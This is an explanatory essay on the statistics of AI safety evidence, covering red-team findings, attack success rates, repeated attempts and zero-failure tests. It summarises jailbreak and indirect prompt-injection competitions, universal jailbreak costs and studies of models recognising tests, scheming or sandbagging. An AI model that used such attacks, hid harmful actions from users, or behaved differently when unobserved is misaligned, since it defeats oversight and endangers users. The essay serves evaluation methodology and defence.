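# What each kind of safety evidence can and cannot establish about a deployed AI system

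## Three kinds of safety claim, and the system they are about

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves harmfully or could help someone do harm. Large developers run these tests before they release a model and publish the results in system cards, which describe the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that regulators have begun to treat these tests as the main factual basis for oversight decisions.

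Most of the evidence comes in four kinds. Red-team findings are failures that people or programs find by deliberately looking for them, often by trying to get around a system's protections. A static benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule. An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without the AI system. A classifier accuracy report gives the error rates of a program that sorts inputs or outputs into harmful and harmless. Once a system is public, its developer also has records of real use.

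In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) treats AI safety evaluations as laboratory experiments and asks what biologists learn to ask about each other's papers: what was measured, and what claims does that support? For example, a standard protein test might show that treated cells contain less of a protein than untreated ones. The test measures only the amount of protein, so it doesn't establish that the treatment suppresses production, because the cells might be breaking the protein down faster. Likewise, showing that a model can spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols doesn't establish that it can help a user rescue a failed experiment.

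### Existence, rate and added harm

For AI systems, the second question has three main answers. We can compare them using an invented assistant that handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 (1 in 100,000) are real attempts to get dangerous help. Let $x$ be an input, meaning the user's message and whatever came before it, and let $h(x)$ be 1 if the assistant's response is harmful by some stated rule and 0 otherwise.

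An existence claim is a claim that the system can produce a given behaviour under at least one stated set of conditions, that is, there is an input $x$ with $h(x)=1$. A tester who gets dangerous instructions out of the assistant once, and can do it again, has established such a claim.

A rate estimate concerns how often the behaviour occurs in a stated population of uses, and how uncertain the figure is. If $P(x)$ is the share of real use that input $x$ makes up, the rate is the expected value of $h$ over real use:

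$$E_P[h]=\sum_x P(x)\,h(x)$$

Suppose that on a typical day 5 of the 100 attempts succeed and every other conversation passes without harm. The rate is then 5 in 10 million, or 1 in 2 million conversations. (Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can bring different responses. In that case $h(x)$ becomes the probability of a harmful response, and the formula stands.)

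A counterfactual risk claim is about how much more harm occurs with the system than would occur without it. With $H$ for the harm done over some period, counted in injuries, say, or in money lost:

$$\Delta = E[H \mid \text{with the system}] - E[H \mid \text{without it}]$$

Suppose four of the five people who got help would have found the same thing just as quickly with a search engine, and the fifth would have given up. Only the fifth can add to $\Delta$, and only if the help leads to harm.

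An existence claim does not establish a rate. Real users may never send the tester's input, in which case $P(x)=0$ and the failure adds nothing to the sum, or thousands of people may send it every day. A rate also does not establish how much harm the system adds. Five successes a day could leave $\Delta$ at zero, or make it very large if one of them helped someone who was one step short of a weapon. $\Delta$ can be above zero even when the measured rate is zero, because answers that the scoring rule counts as harmless can still give useful help.

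Some recent proposals separate the harm expected without AI from the harm that AI adds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), for example, does this in its risk models for cyber offence and biological weapons. Such a calculation needs several inputs besides a failure rate.

### Why absence is harder to support

An absence claim is the claim that, within stated limits, no input or method produces the behaviour. It is the negation of an existence claim. One example proves an existence claim, but proving an absence claim means ruling out the behaviour for every input and every way of prompting the model, giving it tools or training it further that the limits allow.

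Kaur puts the asymmetry in terms of odds. Take the question whether a model is capable of some harmful output at all, and suppose that the test procedure raises a false alarm with probability $\varepsilon$. A reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable by $1/\varepsilon$, so by 100 if $\varepsilon$ is 1%. A clean result, where the failure would be rare even in a capable model, multiplies them by something close to 1, since a capable model would usually have passed too. (A clean result can still put a useful ceiling on a rate, which is a different claim.)

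A model's score on a test can be far below what the model is able to do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark of software vulnerabilities on which testers first found that GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, could exploit 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Another team then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work in steps. The model then exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when given several attempts, so the first result had understated its ability by a factor of at least 14.

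Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. That seems right for an absence claim without limits. But they allow that a narrower claim about misuse may be testable in principle, because evaluators need to consider only what human attackers could get the model to do. Evaluators can have advantages over those attackers, such as access to versions of the model without safety training. They lose this advantage once attackers have the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), either through theft or because the developer published them.

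The wider version of the problem arose in a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. It claimed that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes, and relied on test results to show that the model lacked basic situational awareness and the stealth of the best humans. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes the reviewers' objection that the tests observed behaviour in specific tasks, while the claim concerned the absence of an internal capability. The reviewers also found no proof that the model had not deliberately underperformed. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, noting that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

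A developer can sometimes act without settling whether a model has a dangerous capability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. The companies had not shown that the models gave such help, but being unable to show that they didn't was enough reason to add safeguards.

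### What a figure depends on

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical team whose new method of getting round a model's safety training succeeds in 65% of attacks, against 40% for an older method. These percentages are true of the attacks the team ran. To say that the new method is better in general, the team has to treat them as estimates of quantities in some wider population, and argue that those quantities are the right measure of "better". The same applies to any safety figure, which means little until its publisher has stated what behaviour counts, in which population, per what unit, within what limit on time or attempts, and compared with what.

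A safety claim needs more than a precise definition of the behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues note that a rule counting every response containing the word "hibiscus" as unsafe would be precise but useless. SecureBio, an independent group that tests models for biological risk, describes a more realistic problem in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). An early variant of the OpenAI model responded to some hazardous requests by replacing the dangerous item with a harmless one and continuing to help. SecureBio judged that this could reduce the direct risk, but that the help could still apply to dangerous items, a risk that a count of refusals does not measure.

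The choice of conversations to test matters just as much. OpenAI built one set of tests for GPT-6 Astra around conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the resulting error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The rates are useful for comparing models, but multiplying them by the invented assistant's 10 million daily conversations would not give a valid estimate of its daily errors.

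The choice of unit causes less obvious problems. Kaur examines the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, in which 4 of 328 test prompts (1.2%) led to a response that graders judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the share of those responses that were harmful. That rate matters more to users, since they receive responses. The unit also matters when a tester adapts each attempt to the last. Kaur counts a campaign of a hundred such attempts as one trial, because the attempts are not independent of each other.

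The choice of unit can greatly change a failure rate. Suppose the invented assistant's 100 daily attempts come from five persistent users, who each have 20 conversations and succeed in one. The assistant then fails in 5% of dangerous conversations but with 100% of dangerous users.

That example also depends on how many times people try. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. At $p=1\%$, the chance rises from 1% for one attempt to about 63% for a hundred. Real attackers learn from their failures, so assuming independence may well understate their chances. OpenAI reports results from its tests with adaptive attackers by number of attempts, and counts the model as passing only if it avoids unsafe help in every attempt.

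To test whether a new model has improved, it is enough to compare it with an earlier one. A claim about counterfactual risk requires a comparison with whatever people would otherwise have used. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which deals with models whose weights anyone can download, reports that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools. Without that comparison, a high failure rate does not show that the model adds risk. Calling the failure rate a "probability" can also mislead. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends that benchmark reports use "observed rate" instead and keep "probability" for estimates calibrated against real exposure.

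### The model and the deployed system

A deployed AI system is the model together with the safeguards, tools, settings, access rules and users it has in real use. People outside the developer normally use the model only as part of such a system. A safeguard is anything that limits harmful use, including refusals the model learned in training, filters, monitoring and account bans.

Refusal rates can range from 0% to 100% across variants of the same model. SecureBio tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra built on the same underlying trained model. One task asked for help evading the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. A variant with no biological safeguards refused none of the requests, an early variant with the model's own training but no external filters refused 2.1%, and every variant with the full production safeguards refused all of them. After SecureBio reported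 the 2.1% figure, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the filters.

All of these percentages are correct, but each one alone would give a reader a different idea of the product. The deployed system can also differ between customers. SecureBio points out that a developer may switch the filters off for trusted customers.

Developers have good reasons to test the bare model. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful conversations on GPT-6 Astra without the outer safeguards to check the model's underlying behaviour. Failure rates from such tests will often be higher than the deployed system's, because a filter may catch what the model lets through. They can also be lower, because tools and long accumulated context give a system abilities that a bare model lacks. Reviewers of DeepMind's safety case complained that it left this unclear.

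Capability is what a system can do when someone makes a serious effort to draw it out, which is also different from how often the system does it. SecureBio's early variant scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%, but the score excludes every question the model refused. The score describes what the model knows, and SecureBio says it does not describe the assistance available to users. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also distinguishes in its guide to AI evaluations between whether a model is capable and whether it is useful to someone. A correct answer may not be useful if the user could have looked it up or cannot put it into practice.

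### From the test to real use

Any inference from a test result to a claim about deployment relies on a linking assumption that the result also holds in real use. Part of this assumption concerns the inputs. Kaur writes $Q$ for the distribution of inputs in the test and $P$ for the distribution in deployment. A test without failures limits the failure rate under $Q$, but on its own it doesn't limit the rate under $P$, because the failures may all occur on inputs that are very rare in the test but very common in deployment.

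An explicit assumption repairs this. If no input is more than $k$ times as common in real use as in the test, so that $P(x)\le kQ(x)$ for every $x$, then

$$E_P[h]\le k\,E_Q[h]$$

If the test rate is at most 0.1% and $k=20$, the rate in real use is at most 2%. The value of $k$ is hard to defend, particularly when the users are attackers, who look for inputs that the testers missed.

The formula also assumes that $h$ is the same function in testing and in real use, so that the system would respond to a given input the same way in both. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. It cites work in which Anthropic found internal signs that its model recognised a test in about 26% of problems from a programming benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. The paper stresses that recognising a test need not change behaviour.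 But in experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, covert behaviour rose when the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about being tested.

How much this matters depends on the claim. An existence claim still holds for the test conditions. A rate estimate becomes less reliable, and a claim that a rate is below some limit can turn out false. In an illustration by Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and passes because the limit is 10%. If the test setting suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in deployment is 25%. They propose running the same tasks again in settings that resemble ordinary use and measuring the difference. Where nobody can build such a setting because the task exists only as a test, they would leave the claim about deployment undetermined.

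## Red-team findings

Red-team findings are very strong evidence of what can go wrong, because a claim that a failure is possible needs to hold only under the conditions of the test, however odd they were. They are much weaker evidence of how often failures happen, although people often use them to judge that.

GAO, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, reported on covert tests of popular chatbots in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), a news article based on GAO's summary, describes how the tests were designed. GAO took the four most used platforms as of April 2026 and randomly assigned each to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. All four produced plans that GAO describes as verified and feasible, each in under 12 hours. If that is right, the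 safeguards on those products in spring 2026 did not make such help impossible to get.

### What a finding has to record

A product's name is not enough to identify the system that failed. The networking company Cisco tested 15 models in *proprietary problems* (2026). One of them, Grok 4.1 Fast, had a failure rate under attacks spread over several messages that fell by about 45 percentage points when the testers switched on its reasoning mode. A finding made with reasoning off might therefore not hold with it on. OpenAI, in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), asks outside evaluators to report the model, its reasoning setting, its tools, the software that runs it and the safeguards in place.

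The finding also needs to be reproduced, and randomness in models' responses makes that harder. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reran successful attacks from a public competition against the same models, and many failed the second time. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

A red-team finding can be true even if the attack fails when rerun. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row. If the testers kept a full record, the first success still shows that the system produced the output once. Reruns mainly help catch mistakes in that record, such as a wrong note of which safeguards were on, and show whether anyone else could use the attack. It is useful to publish the number of reruns and how many succeeded.

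Somebody must also judge whether the output is actually harmful. Alarming instructions may be wrong in a way that only a specialist would notice, or may contain nothing dangerous. The judgement is easier with agents, systems that act through tools instead of only writing text. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, programs checked whether an agent had taken a specified forbidden action. In one scenario, the forbidden action was marking an email about a critical deadline as read so that the user would miss it.

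A failure exists however much effort it took to find, but that effort affects who should worry about it. OpenAI gives the example of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body whose experts tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against requests for help with cyberattacks. They found a universal jailbreak, a single reusable way to get around the safeguards, that worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI supplied, and they built special software to apply it. OpenAI argues that testers who put in less effort than a real attacker can miss such a problem, but that too large a budget can make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is. GAO's 12-hour limit is therefore a useful part of its result.

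### What a finding leaves open

GAO's four successes do not give a rate. For that we would need to know how many attempts failed, and we would need some reason to think that the investigators' attempts resembled those of real users. (A developer doesn't need a rate to start fixing the problem.)

It is also unclear who else could do the same. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs public red-teaming competitions for prizes. One set of totals in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 participants, of whom 1,179 (26%) broke a model. The success rate among the general public would presumably be lower, since these participants chose to enter.

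Finding an attack takes more skill than copying one. Dziemian and colleagues identified 63 successful attacks from one participant that were almost identical in wording. Together, they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Anyone who had the text could have repeated them with small changes. This may be one reason why accounts of how hard jailbreaking is conflict so much. Xander Davies of UK AISI says in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking looks very easy if you follow social media and perhaps very hard if you read some companies' papers.

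A finding also doesn't show whether the same help was available elsewhere. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) shows how much this can matter. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four models under identical conditions. It then estimated how much an attacker using its software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

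If someone spent $20,000 and broke GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, that would disprove any claim that they cannot be beaten. But the break would add almost nothing to the risk if Grok would have given equally good help for $58. It would add more if Sol gave better help, which the price of a jailbreak does not measure. FAR.AI's prices also assume a low-effort attacker, and for some models an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

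### What an attack success rate estimates

Testers who make many attempts usually report an attack success rate, the share of a chosen set of attacks that a judge (a person or a program) marks as successful. The largest samples come from public competitions.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at Gray Swan, UK AISI and elsewhere, describes a red-team exercise that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces and services. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, and every model failed at least once on every kind of misbehaviour tested.

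The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analyse was smaller, with 464 participants, 13 models and 271,588 attempts. It tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. An attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and left no sign of it in its reply to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3.2% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

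These competitions prove in many cases that a model can be made to fail. Even Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the second one, failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. The 3.2% success rate is harder to interpret. It divides successes by attempts, and participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging. Dividing the same successes by the 67,634 submissions gives 12.8%. The definition of success matters about as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts, but an attempt counted only if the model also hid the action well enough, which it did in about half of those cases.

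The participants also had advantages that most real attackers lack, since they could see the conversation before the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks of this kind. That seems too strong to me as a general claim, because a better attacker could beat the average participant and most of the models ran with reasoning switched off. They have better grounds for warning that the rates do not measure security in real deployment, since participants spread their effort unevenly.

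Chouldechova and colleagues argue that what an attack success rate estimates depends on a threat model with three parts: a criterion for success, a distribution of harmful goals that attackers might have, and the conditions attackers work under, including their resources and information. Testers use a judge to stand in for the criterion and a list of harmful requests to stand in for the distribution of goals. The paper's two conditions for meaningfully comparing two success rates are conceptual coherence and measurement validity.

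#### Conceptual coherence

Conceptual coherence requires that the two underlying quantities are worth comparing. Chouldechova and colleagues liken two attack methods, with success rates of 0.65 and 0.40, to a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. If the 65% were survival after two years instead, the comparison would be invalid however many patients took part. A larger sample would make each estimate more precise, but it wouldn't make them measure the same thing.

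They argue that published work on jailbreaks makes this mistake. In one comparison, by Huang and colleagues, a new method scored 0.89 and an established one 0.31. The established method was scored on a single response to each harmful request, while the new method generated 392 responses and picked the most promising one to be scored. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%, so much of the gap could come from the extra tries.

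Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repetition alone would succeed. They sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, undisguised, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, and sampled 50 responses to each at a setting that makes responses more random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, with a different judge. That method may therefore have been little better than making the plain request 50 times.

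#### Measurement validity

Measurement validity requires that a test measure the quantity in the threat model, which it may not do if the requests are badly chosen. Some of those 160 "harmful" requests were for things like tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of a provider's rules would forbid. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly allowed. The earlier study had reported a success rate above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and had taken it as a sign of weak safeguards, but a model that answers harmless questions would get the same score.

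The judge can also make more mistakes on one model's responses than on another's, which can make one of two equally safe models look safer.

### Repeated attempts

The Frontier Hazard Tracker reports the chance that a safeguard breaks in one attempt. It reports 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon on requests about chemical weapons, and 2.9% for Astra and 6.2% for Neon on requests about biological weapons.

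These figures describe attacks in Gray Swan's private test set, which draws on its prize competitions. They do not mean that one in 70 chemistry questions gets a dangerous answer, or that one in 70 people who try to poison someone succeeds. Prize competitors are probably more skilled than most people with bad intentions, but attacks they developed against other models may work poorly against a new one. The set also includes both single-message attacks and attacks spread over several messages. Cisco found that switching from single-message to multi-message attacks alone raised GPT-5.4's failure rate from 2.7% to 24.7%, while some other models did better in the longer conversations.

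At 1.4% per attempt, the formula for at least one success in $k$ independent attempts, $1-(1-p)^k$, gives $1-0.986^{50}$, or about 51%, for 50 attempts. The same calculation for the other figures gives:

| Test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 13% | 51% | 94% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 25% | 77% | 99.7% |
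| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7% | 44% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | 47% | 96% | over 99.9% |

On the chemical test, Gemini 4 Neon is about four times as likely as GPT-6.2 Astra to fail on the first attempt, but less than twice as likely to fail at least once in fifty attempts. For a patient attacker, the models differ mainly in how much work the first success takes, which averages 71 attempts for GPT-6.2 Astra and about 18 for Gemini 4 Neon. Whether 71 attempts is a lot depends on the cost of each one. OpenAI makes this point about repeated attempts in general and suggests that evaluators report the expected cost of a success alongside the success rate.

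The table should not be taken as a forecast, because the assumptions behind it can fail in several ways. One is that some requests may be much easier to get answered than others. Let $p_g$ be the chance of success per attempt for a particular harmful goal $g$. The share of goals that an attacker achieves within $k$ attempts is then the average over goals:

$$E_g\left[1-(1-p_g)^k\right]$$

This is never higher than the figure the simple formula gives for the average chance, and it can be far lower. Suppose that 98% of goals have no chance of success and the other 2% have a 70% chance per attempt. The average is again 1.4%, but 50 attempts at a randomly chosen goal now produce a success only about 2% of the time, because extra attempts make no difference for goals that the system never helps with.

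The Llama 2 experiment shows something similar. The earlier study had found that 31% of the same requests succeeded at the first attempt. If every request had had a 31% chance each time, 50 attempts would have broken practically all of them, whereas the actual figure was 83%. (The two studies used different settings and judges, so this is only a rough comparison.)

Unevenness across goals can also help the attacker. Someone who would accept any of several goals can drop the ones the system refuses and concentrate on those where it is vulnerable. In the example above, an attacker who knows which 2% of goals are vulnerable has a 70% chance of succeeding on the first attempt.

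Several models in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied began to fail more often after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found attacks that worked and were reusing them. Attempts that reuse an attack are not independent, so the 271,588 attempts provide less information than the same number of independent ones would. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for the success rate of attacks on agents that use tools. This interval is so narrow that it appears to have been calculated as if every attempt were independent, and a new group of participants could easily produce a rate outside it.

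A deployed system may limit how many attempts an attacker can make. If the developer bans accounts after a few suspicious messages, many attackers will never reach a fiftieth attempt, although some will open new accounts. A per-attempt success rate for the model doesn't account for this limit.

### Comparing versions under a fixed protocol

*Red Teaming*, an earlier abstract by Chouldechova and colleagues, argued that attack success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. Their later version of the argument sets out when such comparisons are sound, which is a more limited claim and easier to defend.

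A developer can test whether an update has made a model harder to break by running the same 1,000 attacks on both versions, with the same judge, the same settings and one attempt each. If successful attacks fall from 40 to 10, the developer has good evidence that the update helps against attacks of this kind. It can also look at the individual attacks to see which ones stopped working and whether any that had failed now work. This comparison doesn't require a realistic sample of attackers, but it doesn't show how often either version would fail in real use.

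Comparisons between companies' models can be useful for the same reason. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that every model in the competition failed at least once, but that failure rates differed sharply. A company choosing a model for an agent that reads its email could reasonably take those rates into account, whereas knowing that every model failed doesn't help it choose. The comparison was fair in some respects, since participants did not know which model they were attacking and most models faced between 130 and 160 people.

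Keeping the conditions equal is harder when people choose their own attacks. Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard* for the 2025 competition gives the same success rate, 2.45%, for OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. But o3 joined late and faced 14,724 attempts, compared with 93,069 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* acknowledges that the late start may have inflated o3's rate, presumably because participants had already had weeks of practice. The two models may therefore differ in robustness despite having the same rate.

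Rankings can also depend on which attacks the testers use. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model and ran them against all the models. Claude Opus 4.5 again did best, failing on 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had clearly done worst in the competition, failed on 45%, fewer than Nova 1 Premier (51%) and Qwen3 VL 235B (53%). The evidence that Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust of these models is therefore fairly good, but the order of the weakest models depends on the test.

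A fixed set of attacks also becomes less informative as developers learn to block it. A falling success rate may then show only that a model resists old attacks. Dziemian and colleagues cite work in which attackers who adapted their methods got past defences that had reported attack success rates of 0%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private and collects new attacks through further competitions, which helps, but new attacks also change what the rate measures. OpenAI describes a similar problem in the capability tests run by METR, a group that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. When METR expanded its set of tasks and changed its testing software, it reported the change and retested models under the new setup. A developer that replaces its attacks can similarly test the previous version of its model against the new ones.

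## What a test with no failures shows

A developer that keeps fixing the failures its testers find will eventually run a test that finds none. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on how many independent trials the test contained and how rare the failure would be.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper limit on $p$ is the rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

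$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Kaur credits this rule of three to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published it in a medical journal in 1983.

AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful responses to them, the limit is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. At that rate, the invented assistant with 10 million conversations a day would fail about 57,000 times daily, and the limit applies only if the prompts match its real traffic. The assistant's true rate was 1 in 2 million. Its developer would need about 6 million conversations in a row without a failure to lower the limit to that rate.

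The 5% describes how the method performs over many tests. If a model's failure rate were exactly 0.57%, one test in twenty would still show no failures. The chance that a particular model is below the limit also depends on what we had reason to believe before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%. Reports should also say whether the limit is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval splits the 5% between its two ends, which raises the limit for the same 520 prompts to 0.71%.

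### How far a clean result should change a belief

Kaur also works out how much a clean result should change what we believed beforehand. The calculation compares two hypotheses about a model: that it fails at some worrying rate $p$, or that it fails half as often. A clean result is more likely under the second hypothesis. Its probability under the first, divided by its probability under the second, is the likelihood ratio:

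$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the earlier odds on the worrying rate by $\Lambda$ gives the odds after the test.

Suppose a model passes all 520 prompts, and we initially thought the two hypotheses were equally likely. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, $\Lambda$ is 0.073, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, $\Lambda$ is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%. At 0.001% and 0.0005%, it falls only to 49.9%. The test helps distinguish the first pair because a model with a 1% rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts on average, so a clean result would be surprising. It barely helps with the last pair because a model with either rate would almost always pass.

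By the same formula, halving the odds takes 138 clean prompts at a failure rate of 1%, 1,386 at 0.1% and 138,629 at 0.001%. These numbers depend on Kaur's choice to compare against a model that fails half as often. With a model that never fails as the comparison, 69 prompts would be enough at 1% and 69,315 at 0.001%. In both cases, a failure that is a thousand times rarer needs a test about a thousand times larger.

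How far the odds need to fall depends on what is at stake. Kaur imagines a regulator who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The odds would then need to fall by a factor of 100, which takes 915 clean prompts at a failure rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

Kaur calls it false certification when a model with a worrying failure rate shows no failures in a test. The probability of this is $(1-p)^n$. The table gives this probability for several failure rates $p$ and test sizes $n$, and its last row uses the invented assistant's rate.

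| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 2 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 95.1% |

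The eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. At a rate of 1%, 299 prompts keep the chance of false certification below 5%, and seven of the eight sets are large enough. At 0.1% it takes 2,995 prompts, which is more than any of them has. (These are the chances that a bad model passes. The chance that a model which passed is bad also depends on how common bad models are.)

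With 520 prompts and a worrying rate of 1%, Kaur finds that a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both results favour the lower rate, although the claim is easy to misread as saying that good news outweighs bad. A model with a 1% rate would fail about five times on average, so one failure favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly 7, and no failures favour it by a factor of nearly 14. Kaur acknowledges that a single failure can instead point towards the worse model. With 520 prompts, this happens only when the worrying rate is below about 0.27%.

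### Related prompts

Test sets often contain many versions of the same request. A model that handles one version safely will probably handle the others safely too, so ten versions provide less information than ten unrelated requests. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. For families of $m$ prompts whose results have a correlation of $r$ within each family, it is

$$1+(m-1)r$$

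Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With families of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts have an effective sample size of about 274, and the limit after a test with no failures rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. With families of 25 and the same correlation, the design effect is 3.4, the effective sample size is about 153, and the limit is 1.9%. If the prompts in each family always succeeded or failed together, 52 families of 10 would amount to 52 trials, with a limit of 5.6%.

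Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the formula for the limit is only a rough shortcut, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure rate. For families of 10, that model gives a limit of about 0.8%, so the shortcut overstates the limit here. A harder problem is that testers can't estimate the correlation $r$ from a clean run, because it contains no failures to compare. They have to estimate it from other data, such as the results of an older model that failed on some of the same prompts.

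Responses to the same prompt are related in a similar way. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 313 undisguised harmful requests. When Microsoft's Phi-4 always chose the most likely next token, it responded harmfully to 1.0% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 27.1% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. Testing one response per request therefore missed many failures, though some of them may occur only once in thousands of responses.

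### Campaigns and positive controls

Kaur counts an adaptive campaign as a single trial, because a tester who has misjudged what kind of approach might work can make a hundred attempts that all fail for the same reason. A second trial must start again with a different tester, or with a new random seed if the tester is automated, and carry nothing over from the first.

The formula above gives an upper limit of 95% on the success rate per campaign after one clean campaign, and 45% after five. If each of the five contained 100 attempts, counting the attempts as 500 trials would give a limit of 0.6%.

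A few campaigns can still provide strong evidence if the method is good at telling bad models from good ones. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a campaign finds the fault in a bad model, and $q_0$ the chance that it reports the fault in an acceptable one. A clean campaign multiplies the odds that the model is bad by

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

Suppose a method succeeds against 90% of bad models and 10% of acceptable ones. One campaign with no failures then multiplies the odds that the model is bad by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which lowers a 50% chance that it is bad to 10%. If the worrying failure rate is 0.1%, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to lower the chance as much.

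Now suppose that the method also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models. A clean campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is bad by only 0.1/0.15, or two thirds, which lowers the probability from 50% to 40%. Five clean campaigns with this method are weaker evidence than one with the other method. Both methods have the same 90% attack success rate against bad models, so readers can't judge from that rate alone how strongly a clean result suggests that a model is acceptable.

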